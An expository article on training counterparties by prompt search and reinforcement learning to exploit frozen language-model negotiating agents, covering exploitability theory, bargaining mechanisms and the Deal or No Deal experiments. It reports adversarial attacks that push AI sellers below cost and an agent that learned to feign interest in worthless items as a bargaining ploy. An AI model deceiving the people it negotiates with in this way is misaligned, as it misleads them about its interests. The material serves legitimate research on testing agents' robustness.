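# Counterparties Trained to Exploit Fixed Negotiating Agents

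## How a counterparty can be trained against a fixed negotiating agent

A negotiating agent is a computer program that bargains for a person or company over a price or contract terms. Many recent agents run on a large language model, a neural network that reads and writes text, and follow written instructions about what to buy or sell and on what terms. An agent is fixed, or frozen, when its model, instructions and settings all stay the same. Its replies may still vary between conversations because language models pick their words partly by chance, but the probability of a given reply to the same messages does not change.

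The counterparty, meaning the other side in the negotiation, can practise against a fixed agent by negotiating with it repeatedly and recording what each approach earned. An optimisation procedure then uses these results to look for approaches that earn more. A trained counterparty is one that search or machine learning has improved in this way against a particular fixed agent or a set of them. Researchers have used the method on simulated robots, on bluffing games and, in several studies from 2026, on language models that haggle over prices.

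### Forty units to divide

In one experiment in *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026), a seller's agent negotiates a one-day rental of a graphics processor with a buyer. Providing the rental costs the owner 40, and the buyer values it at 80, but neither side sees the other's figure. The two sides take turns, up to ten in total, and on each turn a side may send a message, make a formal move such as an offer, or do both.

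The seller's reservation price, the lowest it can accept without a loss, is 40. The buyer's, the highest it can pay without a loss, is 80. Each side's outside option, which is what it gets if the talks fail, is zero. A side's surplus is what it gains from a deal over its outside option, so at a price p the seller's surplus is p − 40 and the buyer's is 80 − p. The two always add up to 40. A price of 60 gives each side 20, and a price of 70 gives the seller 30 and the buyer 10.

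Economists call the range between the two reservation prices the zone of possible agreement. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* that neither side knows at the outset how wide this zone is or whether it exists. If the buyer valued the rental at only 35, no price would suit both sides, and the sensible outcome would be no deal.

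### What changes when one side stands still

If both sides learn, each faces an opponent that keeps changing. A low opening offer that works this week may fail next week because the seller's agent has learned to refuse it. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, describe this as non-stationarity, meaning that each learner's changes alter the results the other gets. Training against a fixed seller's agent avoids this problem.

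The buyer then faces a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, the moves available in each, fixed probabilities of reaching each next situation after a move, and a reward. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formulates price bargaining this way. The situation is the conversation so far, together with the product description, the list price and the buyer's private budget. The move is the buyer's next message and offer. The seller's reply produces the next situation, and the buyer receives the reward when the talks end. For the processor rental, the reward would be 80 − p, or zero if there is no deal.

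Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, a study of attacks on simulated robots, set out the general step. Adapted to alternating turns, it runs as follows. Let π(b | s, a) be the chance that the fixed agent answers with b when the buyer makes move a in situation s, and let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the chance that the rules of the game then lead to situation s′. From the buyer's side, the chance of reaching s′ is

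T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s, a) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The right-hand side changes from one session to the next only if π changes. The fixed agent has become part of the environment, like a slot machine with unknown but constant odds. Gleave and colleagues also argue that this is realistic for deployed systems. Operators of safety-critical software usually validate a model and then freeze it so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

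The argument still holds when the buyer cannot see the seller's cost and when both sides can gain at once. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) contains a proof that covers hidden information in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) makes the same reduction for games that are not zero-sum. In the rental case, the argument holds because even if the seller's cost differs between sessions, each possible reply to a given conversation still has a fixed chance, averaged over the costs the seller might have. The argument would fail if the agent carried memories from one session into the next or if an operator kept rewriting its instructions.

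Training against a fixed opponent is much easier than training against one that keeps changing, as work on the bluffing game Liar's Poker shows. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Solly by having it play its own current version, then trained opponents against frozen snapshots of it. They wanted to find the best response, the strategy that earns the most against a given fixed strategy, to estimate Solly's exploitability (a formal measure from game theory). Because the snapshot did not change, a small network with three layers of 64 units was enough, and one with layers four times as wide did no better. Solly won 44% of 1,000 two-player hands against such an opponent. Dewey and colleagues call their best-response scores a lower bound, since a perfect exploiter might win more. Likewise, a trainer who finds no weakness in a negotiating agent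 has shown only that this particular search did not find one.

According to *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), older bargaining methods mostly estimated how the opponent bids and what it accepts, then derived a reply from that estimate by analysis. Prompt search and reinforcement learning can skip the estimate because they need only a numerical score at the end of each session.

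### Prompt search

Prompt search improves the counterparty by rewriting its instructions without changing its model. The trainer starts with a few sets of instructions for the buyer's agent, perhaps saying little more than to buy the rental as cheaply as possible. A language model writes several variants of each. The trainer runs each variant through a number of sessions against the fixed seller's agent and computes its average surplus. The language model then writes new variants of the best few, and the process repeats. After some rounds, the trainer keeps the variant with the highest average.

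For example, one variant might tell the buyer to open at 50, and another might tell it to open at 20 and mention a rival supplier. If the first settles at 62 on average and the second at 51, they score 18 and 29, and the second goes forward. This selection doesn't require knowing why mentioning the rival supplier helped or whether that supplier exists.

The search can be small. In their profit-driven version, Wang and colleagues ran five rounds, each time writing three variants of each parent and keeping four, for a total of about 60 variants. If each variant played 20 sessions (an assumed figure), the search would take about 1,200 short conversations.

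Scores need to be averaged because the fixed agent's replies vary. The top scorer out of 60 wins partly by luck, so its score during the search overstates how well it performs. A fair test needs new sessions, and Wang and colleagues ran 20 for each winner.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the counterparty's model itself by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. The trainer has the model play a batch of complete negotiations and scores each one by its final payoff. The trainer then updates the weights so that choices from high-scoring negotiations become more likely and choices from low-scoring ones less likely. The updated model plays the next batch.

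The amount that counts as a good result depends on the product and the two reservation prices, so it makes sense to compare sessions that began from the same point. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Bergemann and colleagues ran with groups of eight. Suppose that eight sessions over the processor rental earn the buyer 0, 10, 10, 15, 15, 20, 20 and 30. The mean is 15 and the standard deviation is about 8.3. The session that earned 30 gets a score of (30 − 15) / 8.3, or about +1.8, the failed one gets about −1.8, and the two that earned 15 get 0, so they don't affect the update. The update raises the probability of everything the buyer wrote in the best session, including the parts that didn't help, and the effects of those parts cancel out only over many sessions.

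Training a counterparty against a fixed agent takes many sessions. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers against frozen buyers with 128 negotiations per update. The models they tested had each gone through 56 to 104 updates, or roughly 7,000 to 13,000 negotiations. They used a formula to reward the sellers at the end of each session. They did not score single turns, because that requires either a judge or a rule about good concessions, and such a rule would build in the strategy the model is supposed to find. They also left the frozen buyer's words out of the update, so a trainer needs the weights of its own model but not those of the fixed agent.

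The payoff formula has to be right. Bergemann and colleagues gave their model a payoff of zero both for walking away and for accepting a deal at a loss. Reinforcement learning then pushed the model towards closing deals, and it lost most of the surplus it had gained in an earlier stage of training. They also penalized the model for drifting too far from its starting version, which keeps its language coherent.

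Prompt search produces instructions that a person can read, and it can work with far fewer sessions than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can in principle learn patterns of timing and wording that would be hard to write down as instructions.

### Self-play and handwritten tactics

Self-play trains an agent against copies of itself that keep learning. Bergemann and colleagues instead used a fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for their reinforcement-learning stage, partly because this keeps the rewards stationary and partly because two agents that adapt to each other can settle into degenerate habits. Piche and colleagues note that an agent trained only against its newest version may do well against recent copies but badly against old ones, so they mixed stored older versions into the training.

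Self-play builds general competence and does not target one particular seller's weaknesses, but it can still produce agents that exploit them by accident. Piche and colleagues found that agents trained together with ordinary reinforcement learning became greedy enough to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that cooperated too readily with them.

Liu and colleagues tested their buyer against sellers instructed to beg, to insult, or to refuse nearly everything. Handwritten tactics like these start from a person's guess and don't change in response to results. Training, however, keeps the tactics that get better results, including ones nobody put into the instructions. In an early example, a negotiator learned to feign interest in something worthless to it so that it could give it up later as a concession.

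### How much practice the trainer can get

How much any of this threatens an agent in real use depends on the trainer's access to it. With the most access, the trainer can start fresh sessions with the agent itself at will and replay the same opening thousands of times. Gleave and colleagues assume this and call it black-box access, since the weights stay hidden. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) calls much the same arrangement grey-box. Both loops then run exactly as described, and the exploits they find already work on the real target. An agent's own developer has this access, and anyone who can buy the same agent and run it privately may have it too.

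A buyer who meets the agent only as a customer can hold a limited number of live sessions, because each one takes time and may end in a binding purchase. It would also be hard to present 7,000 negotiations over one graphics processor as ordinary shopping. A few dozen sessions might still be enough to choose among a handful of prompt variants.

The trainer may also practise offline, on a copy of the agent or on a similar open model. This uses up no live sessions, but it helps only if tactics transfer, meaning that those learned against one agent also work against another. The evidence so far is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained their buyer against a seller running on Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The buyer earned an average reward of 0.77 against that seller, where 1 means the whole surplus, and 0.41 against GPT-5.4, which it had not faced in training. GPT-5.4 earned only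 0.18 when it played the buyer against the same seller. One of the sellers that Tabacof and Joglekar trained made most of its gains against a buyer from the same model family as its training partners. They had only one test buyer per family, so they could not tell whether the family or the individual model explained the result. A trainer without a suitable open model might try to build a stand-in. The attack in *Imitating Opponent to Win* includes a step that learns to imitate the victim.

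### A larger share, or a deal worse than none

A trained buyer can shrink the seller's gain or push the seller into a loss. At any price between 40 and 80, the seller does at least as well as with no deal. A buyer who talks the seller down from 60 to 45 cuts the seller's gain from 20 to 5. Below 40, the seller loses money on the rental and would have been better off refusing. Economists say that an agent that never accepts such a deal satisfies individual rationality.

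Wang and colleagues got both results in the 40/80 setting. With GPT-5.2 as the seller, the buyer's average surplus rose from 17.85 before the search to 36.75 after it. If every session ended in a deal, the average price was about 43, leaving the seller around 3 of the 40 units of surplus. With GPT-OSS-120B as the seller, the buyer's average surplus rose from about 29 to 60.26. A buyer cannot earn more than 40 unless the price falls below the seller's cost, and the average price must have been around 20 or lower, about half that cost.

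The difference matters for defence, because a few lines of software that reject any price under 40 would stop the below-cost deals but not a deal at 43. Liu and colleagues put a similar check into their training environment, which intercepted any reply in which the seller breached its cost limit, so their buyer's gains came from taking a larger share.

A seller's cost is the right price floor only if its outside option is worth zero. In a transcript from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained seller with a cost of $18.75 accepted $19.00 from the first buyer it dealt with. A floor set at cost would have allowed the sale, because the price was 25 cents above cost. The seller never spoke to the two other available buyers, one of whom had a hidden budget of $40.11.

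## Theory: when a fixed bargaining strategy can be exploited

Game theory has an exact measure of how badly an opponent can exploit a fixed strategy in a zero-sum game. Bargaining is not zero-sum, so the measure does not apply, but researchers who test negotiating agents still use its vocabulary. The reasons the measure fails for bargaining suggest what to measure instead.

### Exploitability in zero-sum games

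A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard result that in two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the most it can secure against the worst possible opponent. This amount is the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors for a stake of 1, the value is 0, and a player guarantees it by choosing each move with probability 1/3.

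Exploitability compares the value with what a best response would win. If σ is the fixed strategy, τ is any strategy the opponent might use, u(τ, σ) is the opponent's average winnings, and v is the value of the game to the opponent, then

exploitability(σ) = max_τ u(τ, σ) − v

Suppose a player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to always throw paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25. The game's value is 0, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who always throws rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum.

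The formula ignores how hard the best response is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line of play and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. They suggest also asking how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win. This matters in practice because Go programs far stronger than any human have lost to weak opponents trained against them.

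### Why a failed attack proves little

Computing an exact best response requires working through every situation the game can reach. This takes 30 microseconds in Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker. It is infeasible in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has roughly 10^160 decision points, and a negotiation in free text is no easier. Researchers therefore build or train an attacker and report what it wins, as in the Liar's Poker tests of Solly. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

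The bound can be far too low. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested programs from an annual computer poker competition. They measured winnings in thousandths of a big blind, the forced bet that opens each hand. The matches among the top three programs of 2016 were all decided by less than 24 of these units per hand, so the programs looked about equally good. Their attacker used each program's own strategy to infer which cards it probably held, then looked one action ahead. It won more than 3,180 units per hand from each of the four competition programs they tested, more than four times the 750 that a program would lose by folding every hand.

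A failed attack can make an exploitable program look sound. This could have happened with a fifth program, which its designers had prepared for only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. When the attacker also used only these four, it lost 536 per hand, although an exact calculation showed that a perfect opponent with the same actions would have won 90. When Lisý and Bowling let the attacker choose among 56 bet sizes in the last two betting rounds, it won 2,403.

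Delaying its bets also helped the attacker against one of the competition programs. It won 619 per hand when it could bet from the start and 5,062 when Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two rounds. Without that restriction, it bet too early and caused the program to fold.

An attacker that learns can also fail because it never gets a first success to learn from. Timbers and colleagues trained one against chess programs built on the AlphaZero design, which learns by playing itself. It beat a version trained for 50,000 steps but none trained for 100,000 or more. The researchers attributed this to a lack of learning signal, since the attacker started from random play and never won against the stronger versions.

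Bargaining usually gives a learner more feedback, because even a small gain, such as paying 62 instead of 65, improves its score. Learning is harder against a seller that has rejected every offer so far, because every tactic has scored zero.

### Why the definition does not fit bargaining

In a zero-sum game, the opponent that earns the most against a strategy also does it the most harm. In bargaining, these can be different opponents. In the processor rental example, the seller has a cost of 40 and the buyer values the rental at 80. A buyer who refuses every offer does the seller the most harm, but leaves both with nothing. The buyer who earns the most makes a deal, and the seller may also profit from it.

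The formula also subtracts the value of the game, but bargaining has no single value. Suppose the seller insists on 70 and the buyer will pay no more than 70. Neither gains by changing only its own strategy, because a higher ask or a lower offer would mean no deal. The same is true at every price from 40 to 80, so each is an equilibrium, and the seller's surplus ranges from 0 to 40 across them.

Bergemann and colleagues review the two best-known ways economists have proposed to pick out one price. John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950 predicts an equal split when both sides stand to lose the same from failure, which means a price of 60 in the rental example. In Ariel Rubinstein's model of 1982, the sides alternate offers while delay makes the prize less valuable, and there is only one equilibrium in which all threats are believable. Both results depend on facts that a negotiating agent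 seldom knows, such as the other side's valuation or how much a delay hurts it. A price of 60 is a reasonable benchmark, but a seller who gets 55 hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

The seller also cannot fall back on the strategy with the best guaranteed result, as a poker player can. The buyer can always refuse, so no seller can guarantee a profit above zero, and any seller that never sells below cost guarantees zero. By this standard, a seller that gives in to every buyer at 40.01 is as good as one that holds out for 70.

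### Three measures that can replace it

Three quantities together do most of the work that exploitability does in poker:

- The agent's loss is its average surplus against ordinary counterparties minus its average surplus against a trained one.
- The counterparty's gain is its average surplus after training minus its average surplus before.
- The bad-deal rate is the share of sessions in which the agent accepts a deal worse than its outside option.

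The counterparty's gain is the easiest to measure, because the trainer already records it as the score, but it need not come at the other side's expense. Suppose an untrained buyer pays 60 in half its sessions and walks out of the rest, so that each side averages 10. After training, the buyer closes every session at 58. Its average rises by 12 to 22, and the seller's rises by 8 to 18, so the buyer's gain is not exploitation.

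The agent's loss is closer to what its owner cares about, but its size depends on which counterparties are treated as ordinary. A seller that does poorly against everyone has little surplus left to lose to a trained buyer. Where possible, a tester should report the agent's surplus against several kinds of ordinary counterparty as well as against the trained one.

The bad-deal rate needs no baseline, because even one deal beyond a party's reservation price is a failure. It does not detect a buyer who only takes a larger share of the surplus. Bergemann and colleagues define the utility of a bad deal as minus infinity, so a single one would make any average minus infinity. They report bad deals separately from the share of surplus. They also report the deal rate, which matters because an agent can raise its share of the surplus in completed deals by failing to close the difficult ones.

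### A seller that concedes on a schedule

In the same rental, a conceding seller first asks 75 and lowers its ask by 5 after each refusal until it reaches 45. An ordinary buyer might accept the fourth ask, 60, which gives each side 20.

A buyer trained against this seller learns that the seller always lowers its price, so it refuses six times and accepts the seventh ask. It needs no clever wording to do this. It pays 45 and earns 35, leaving the seller 5. The agent's loss and the counterparty's gain are both 15. The bad-deal rate is zero because 45 still covers the seller's cost.

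Now suppose the seller breaks off the talks with probability 0.3 after each refusal. A buyer who waits for the third ask must get through two refusals, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. That buyer then pays 65 and gains 15, so the expected gain is 0.49 × 15 = 7.35. This is the buyer's best plan, because the expected gain is 5 from accepting the first ask, 7 from the second, 6.86 from the fourth, and less from later ones. The seller expects to earn 0.49 × 25 = 12.25, more than twice what it earned before, but it loses about half the deals.

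The general rule is simple. The buyer's surplus at the kth ask is 5k, so waiting one more round is worthwhile when the chance of a break-off is less than 1/(k + 1). The results for several break-off probabilities are:

| Chance of breaking off | Ask the buyer accepts | Deals completed | Seller's average surplus | Buyer's average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 100% | 5 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 53% | 2.66 | 18.60 |
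| 0.3 | 65 | 49% | 12.25 | 7.35 |
| 0.4 | 70 | 60% | 18 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 75 | 100% | 35 | 5 |

A small chance of breaking off makes the seller worse off. At a chance of 0.1, the buyer still waits for 45, and the seller loses 47% of its sales. If the chance is above 0.5, the buyer takes the first ask, so the seller never has to break off and gets 35 of the 40 units.

The last row looks attractive only because the buyer's value is 80. A buyer who values the rental at 60 can't accept 75 without a loss. With a break-off chance of 0.6, this buyer does best by waiting for the ask of 55, but the talks last that long in under 3% of sessions. The seller can't tell the two buyers apart, so it would lose nearly all sales to buyers who value the rental at 60.

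### A fixed price and the deals it loses

Suppose then that buyers' values are spread evenly between 40 and 80, and that the seller makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer of 60. Half the buyers accept, and the seller earns 20 from each of them, or 10 per buyer overall. Buyers who accept have an average value of 70, so they gain an average of 10 each, or 5 per buyer overall. The possible surplus averages 20 per buyer, and the remaining 5 is lost because buyers with values between 40 and 60 don't buy. No other single price earns the seller more, since the seller's average surplus at price p is (p − 40)(80 − p)/40, which peaks at 60.

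Training doesn't help a buyer facing a posted price. If the price is between 50 and 70, a buyer who values the rental at 70 should accept and one who values it at 50 should refuse, whatever the seller's cost or plans. A strategy that is best whatever the other side does is called dominant. *Robust Trading Mechanisms* (Hagerty and Rogerson, 1987) showed that posted prices are essentially the only way for one buyer and one seller to trade that gives each side a dominant strategy. Under any other procedure, at least one side can do better by learning how the other behaves, as a trained counterparty does.

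*Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices* (Hagen and Hernando-Veciana, 2021) extends the result to bargaining over several goods at once, which is closer to a supply contract than to a single rental. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) drops the assumption that traders play an equilibrium and has each one reason only a limited number of steps about what the other will do. If nobody can observe how many steps a trader reasons, only a posted price drawn at random still gives traders the right incentives. All of these results concern prices that really are fixed, so they don't cover a language model that states a final price and then accepts less after a sad story.

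The conceding seller would have done better than a posted price against buyers who had not learned to wait. Suppose each buyer accepts as soon as the ask is no higher than its value. Buyers with values of 75 or more pay 75, those with values between 70 and 75 pay 70, and so on. An eighth of the buyers accept each of the seven asks, so the seller averages (35 + 30 + 25 + 20 + 15 + 10 + 5)/8 = 17.5. If all buyers wait for the last ask, the schedule amounts to a posted price of 45, and the seller averages only 4.4. With a mix of the two kinds of buyer, the schedule earns more than the fixed price of 60 as long as fewer than about 57% of buyers have learned to wait.

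The owner of a selling agent may therefore have good reason to deploy an exploitable strategy. In a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five off-the-shelf language models, Bergemann and colleagues found that the most successful model opened with a price far above cost and then conceded enough to close the deal. It had the highest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate, though none of its opponents had practised against it.

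### Hidden values on both sides

The seller could avoid the 5-unit loss at the fixed price of 60 by charging 40, which would complete every worthwhile deal but earn it nothing. When both sides hide their values, some loss becomes unavoidable. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves this for a buyer and a seller of one object, each of whom knows its own value but only the range and likelihood of the other's. If the two ranges overlap, and every value within them is possible, no bargaining procedure can guarantee all at once that the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, that neither side expects to lose by taking part, and that no outsider pays a subsidy.

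The difficulty is that a buyer with a high value can always behave like one with a low value, so a procedure that completes every worthwhile deal must leave high-value buyers enough surplus that they gain nothing by pretending. The same goes for low-cost sellers. If both sides' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, this surplus must average 16.7 for each side, or 33.3 in total, but trade creates an average of only 16.7. The 16.7 shortfall is the subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate.

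They also found the procedure that captures the most surplus in this case without a subsidy. The object is sold only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. This completes 56% of the worthwhile deals but captures 84% of the possible surplus, because the deals that fail are the ones with the least to gain. In one game that achieves this, each side names a price at the same moment, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, both sides shade their prices. A seller with a cost of 40 names 51.7 and a buyer with a value of 60 names 48.3, so they fail to trade even though a price of 50 would have given each of them 10.

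The theorem assumes that values are spread over a whole range. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example without such a range, in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a posted price of 2 completes every worthwhile deal. The theorem also assumes that each side's benefit is its value for the object plus or minus the money it pays or receives. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) relaxes this second assumption and finds that efficient trade is then possible if preferences do not depend too strongly on the private information. A company renting out processors probably fits the second assumption, so this exception is unlikely to apply to it.

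The theorem implies that no instructions, however well written, can make a fixed agent close every worthwhile deal without ever giving away more than it needs to. When a counterparty has learned the agent's weaknesses, the owner has to choose how many sales to give up in exchange for better terms on the rest.

### The value of commitment

Being fixed can also work in an agent's favour. Suppose two parties must divide 100, and a fixed agent refuses any division that gives it less than 70. A counterparty training against it asks for 50, then 40, then 35, and scores zero every time. The most it can get is 30, so accepting 30 is its best response, and training leads it there. It accepts more reliably the more it trains, whereas a newcomer who meets the agent once might ask for 50, mistake the refusal for a bluff, and walk away.

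The refusal has to be credible, meaning that the agent refuses every time, however the counterparty phrases its request. If a particular message gets the agent to accept 40, the counterparty's best response is to send that message. An optimisation procedure is well suited to finding such a message because it can try thousands. An agent built on a language model may be fixed, in that nobody changes it, and still lack a credible commitment to refuse.

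Firmness hurts an agent when the other side is firm too. If two agents each insist on 70 out of 100, they never agree, and each gets zero. A flexible agent splits evenly with other flexible agents and accepts 30 from stubborn ones. If a fraction x of counterparties are stubborn, a stubborn agent averages 70(1 − x) and a flexible one averages 50(1 − x) + 30x. The two are equal at x = 0.4. Below that, stubborn agents get more on average, so more owners would choose stubbornness until 40% of agents were stubborn. At that point, everyone would average 42, compared with 50 if all were flexible, and in 16% of meetings both sides would be stubborn and get nothing.

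This calculation assumes that agents can't recognise one another and that owners choose between only two types. It also leaves out the possibility that developers keep training their agents against each other, as researchers have tried with language models.

The closest experimental evidence comes from an early stage of Bergemann and colleagues' training, when the model imitated synthetic bargaining examples before reinforcement learning. It learned to hold out for good terms, which roughly doubled its share of the surplus but led it to close fewer deals. They did not design the experiment to test commitment, and the model didn't refuse consistently, so the result shows only that holding out loses deals even against a fixed opponent that isn't especially stubborn.

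### The trainer's own exposure

A strategy that exploits one opponent may do badly against another. Always throwing paper beats a player who always throws rock, but loses every round to one who always throws scissors. Equilibrium play, which chooses each move a third of the time, is safe against everyone but only breaks even on average against the player who always throws rock. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) reduced this conflict in small poker games by training an agent to use the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc poker, the agent earned about 1.0 big blinds per hand against weak opponents, compared with 0.5 for a similar agent trained only in self-play, and it did no worse against equilibrium opponents.

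Safe exploitation is the study of how to profit from an opponent's mistakes while limiting the risk. A main tool is the restricted Nash response, in which the trainer builds a model of the opponent and then solves an altered game where the opponent must follow the model with probability p and may play anything otherwise. At p = 0 the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

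Suppose the opponent is modeled as always throwing rock, and p is 0.5. The solution is to throw paper two-thirds of the time and rock the rest. If the model is right, this strategy wins an average of 0.67 per round, compared with 1 for always throwing paper. If the model is wrong, it loses at most an average of 0.33 per round, while always throwing paper could lose 1.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, found an even better tradeoff in Leduc poker. Against an opponent that called bets too often, and with an exact model of its play, setting p at 0.5 captured 46% of the gain of a full best response with 6% of its exploitability. They then built an agent that calculates the exploitability of each new strategy and plays only those within a set limit. They tested it against a decoy that deliberately played badly until the agent began exploiting it, then switched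 to punishing the agent. The agent lost 1.25 chips per hand without the limit and 0.009 with it.

The owner of a negotiating agent could set a similar trap by letting buyers practise on a soft version and then replacing it with a firm one. A change of settings would do the same damage unintentionally. If the seller starts breaking off with probability 0.3, the buyer who has learned to wait for 45 has an expected surplus of 4.12, compared with 7.35 for a buyer who accepts the third ask. If the seller switches to a single final price of 60, the waiting buyer gets nothing, while accepting would have given a surplus of 20.

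Trainers can't directly apply Li and Huang's check to bargaining, because it measures risk relative to the value of the game and has to search the whole game to find it. Instead, they can run the finished counterparty against a range of other sellers and see how much it loses compared with an untrained one. A price limit in software doesn't prevent a badly adapted buyer from missing deals.

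## Early experiments: negotiators trained against frozen partners

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained a program to bargain in ordinary English against a partner that never changed, then tested it on people. The program became much better at beating its practice partner but earned no more from people than it had before the training. Later researchers have repeated the experiment with other practice partners, and a separate group has had more success training adversaries against a model of people.

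### Books, hats and balls

Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. They exchange messages, and then each separately records who gets what. If the records match, each player scores the value of the items it received; otherwise both score zero. After ten turns, either player may end the talks without a deal, which also gives both zero.

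The values are drawn at random, but every item is worth something to at least one player and some items are worth something to both, so the players can't both score 10. No item has a negative value, so no deal can be worse than walking out. The bad-deal rate is therefore always zero, and exploitation can show up only as a smaller share for the victim.

Lewis and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to play the game with each other. This produced 5,808 conversations over 2,236 combinations of items and values. Conversations averaged 6.6 turns, and turns averaged 7.6 words. About 80% of conversations ended in a deal, and the average score was 6.0.

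### A practice partner that imitates people

The researchers first trained a neural network to predict, word by word, what the people in these conversations wrote, given one player's item values. The resulting imitation model wrote fluent English but bargained poorly because it compromised too readily.

The researchers then made two copies of the model, froze one, and trained the other by having it negotiate with the frozen copy. They called this self-play, although only one copy was learning. When they updated both, the models drifted away from human language. Freezing one copy helped keep the conversation in English, as did giving the learner one update on the human conversations after every four updates based on scores.

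The score-based updates used REINFORCE, an early reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each word that the learner wrote, the algorithm computes

R = γ^(T − t) · (r − μ)

where r is the learner's score in that conversation, μ is its average score so far, T is the length of the conversation, t is the position of the word, and γ is 0.95. If R is positive, the update makes the word more likely in that context, and if R is negative, less likely. Suppose the average so far is 5.5 and the learner scores 8. The last word gets an R of 2.5, a word 20 places earlier gets 0.9, and the first word of a 50-word conversation gets 0.2. Most of the credit goes to the closing words, even where an opening demand decided the result. Training took 4,086 simulated conversations.

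### Planning by simulation

Lewis and colleagues also gave the agent a way to plan while it negotiates, called dialogue rollouts. Before sending a message, the agent drafts 10 candidates. For each one, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides' lines itself, and averages the points it would score. It then sends the candidate with the highest average. This takes 50 simulated conversations per message and does not change the model's weights.

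Planning corrects a bias in pure imitation. There are few ways to accept an offer and many ways to word a counter-offer, so a model that picks probable messages tends to accept. Suppose accepting would bring 5 points, and the five continuations after a counter-offer bring 10, 10, 0, 6 and 10. The counter-offer averages 7.2 points, which is more than 5, so the planner sends it. The planner lowers the score of any continuation whose final division is unclear, because the negotiators score zero if their records of the deal don't match.

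The planner simulates the other side's lines using a network trained on the same human conversations. Both methods therefore depend on how well the imitation model imitates a real person.

### What the frozen partner lost

The researchers tested four versions of the agent on new combinations of items and values, against the frozen imitation model and against people. The scores below count a failed negotiation as zero.

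| Version of the agent | Agent's and frozen model's points | Deals with frozen model | Agent's and person's points | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 and 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 and 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 and 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 and 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 and 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 and 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 and 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 and 4.2 | 57.2% |

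Against the frozen model, the agent that used both planning and reinforcement learning scored 2.9 points more than the imitation-only version, and the frozen model scored 1.3 points less. The rest of the agent's gain came from closing more deals and dividing the items better. The share of deals that neither side could improve without hurting the other rose from 49.6% to 74.8%. Planning alone raised the agent's score by 1.9 points and lowered the partner's by only 0.4, so most of its gain wasn't exploitation. Reinforcement learning alone raised the agent's score by 1.7 points and lowered the partner's by 1.3.

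In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) retrained the agent by the same method and had it negotiate with the frozen imitation model over two books, a hat and three balls. The agent valued the books at 1 each, and the hat and each ball at 2. The imitation model valued the hat at 7, the balls at 1 each and the books at nothing. The agent asked for the balls and the hat, and the imitation model replied "deal", which gave the agent 8 points and its partner 0. If the agent had taken the balls and the books instead, it would still have scored 8, and its partner would have scored 7 with the hat. The agent's training did not reward it for finding that deal, because its partner would accept the other one.

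### Feigned interest

The best-known result in *Deal or No Deal?* is a tactic that Lewis and colleagues noticed in the agents' conversations. In their example, the agent that uses both methods negotiates with a person over four books, two hats and a ball. The agent values each hat at 5 and the books and ball at zero. The person values each book at 1, and each hat and the ball at 2.

The agent opens by offering the person the ball if it can have everything else, including the four books that are worthless to the agent. The person refuses, claiming the ball would bring them nothing, although it is worth 2 points. The agent then says it needs the hats and the person can have the rest. The person accepts. The agent scores 10 out of 10 and the person scores 6.

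The agent lost no points by conceding, because both of its proposals were worth 10 points to it. The concession raised the value of its offer to the person from 2 points to 6. If each had taken one hat and the person had also taken the books and the ball, the person would have scored 8 and the agent 5. Someone who knew that the agent wanted only the hats might have held out for that split.

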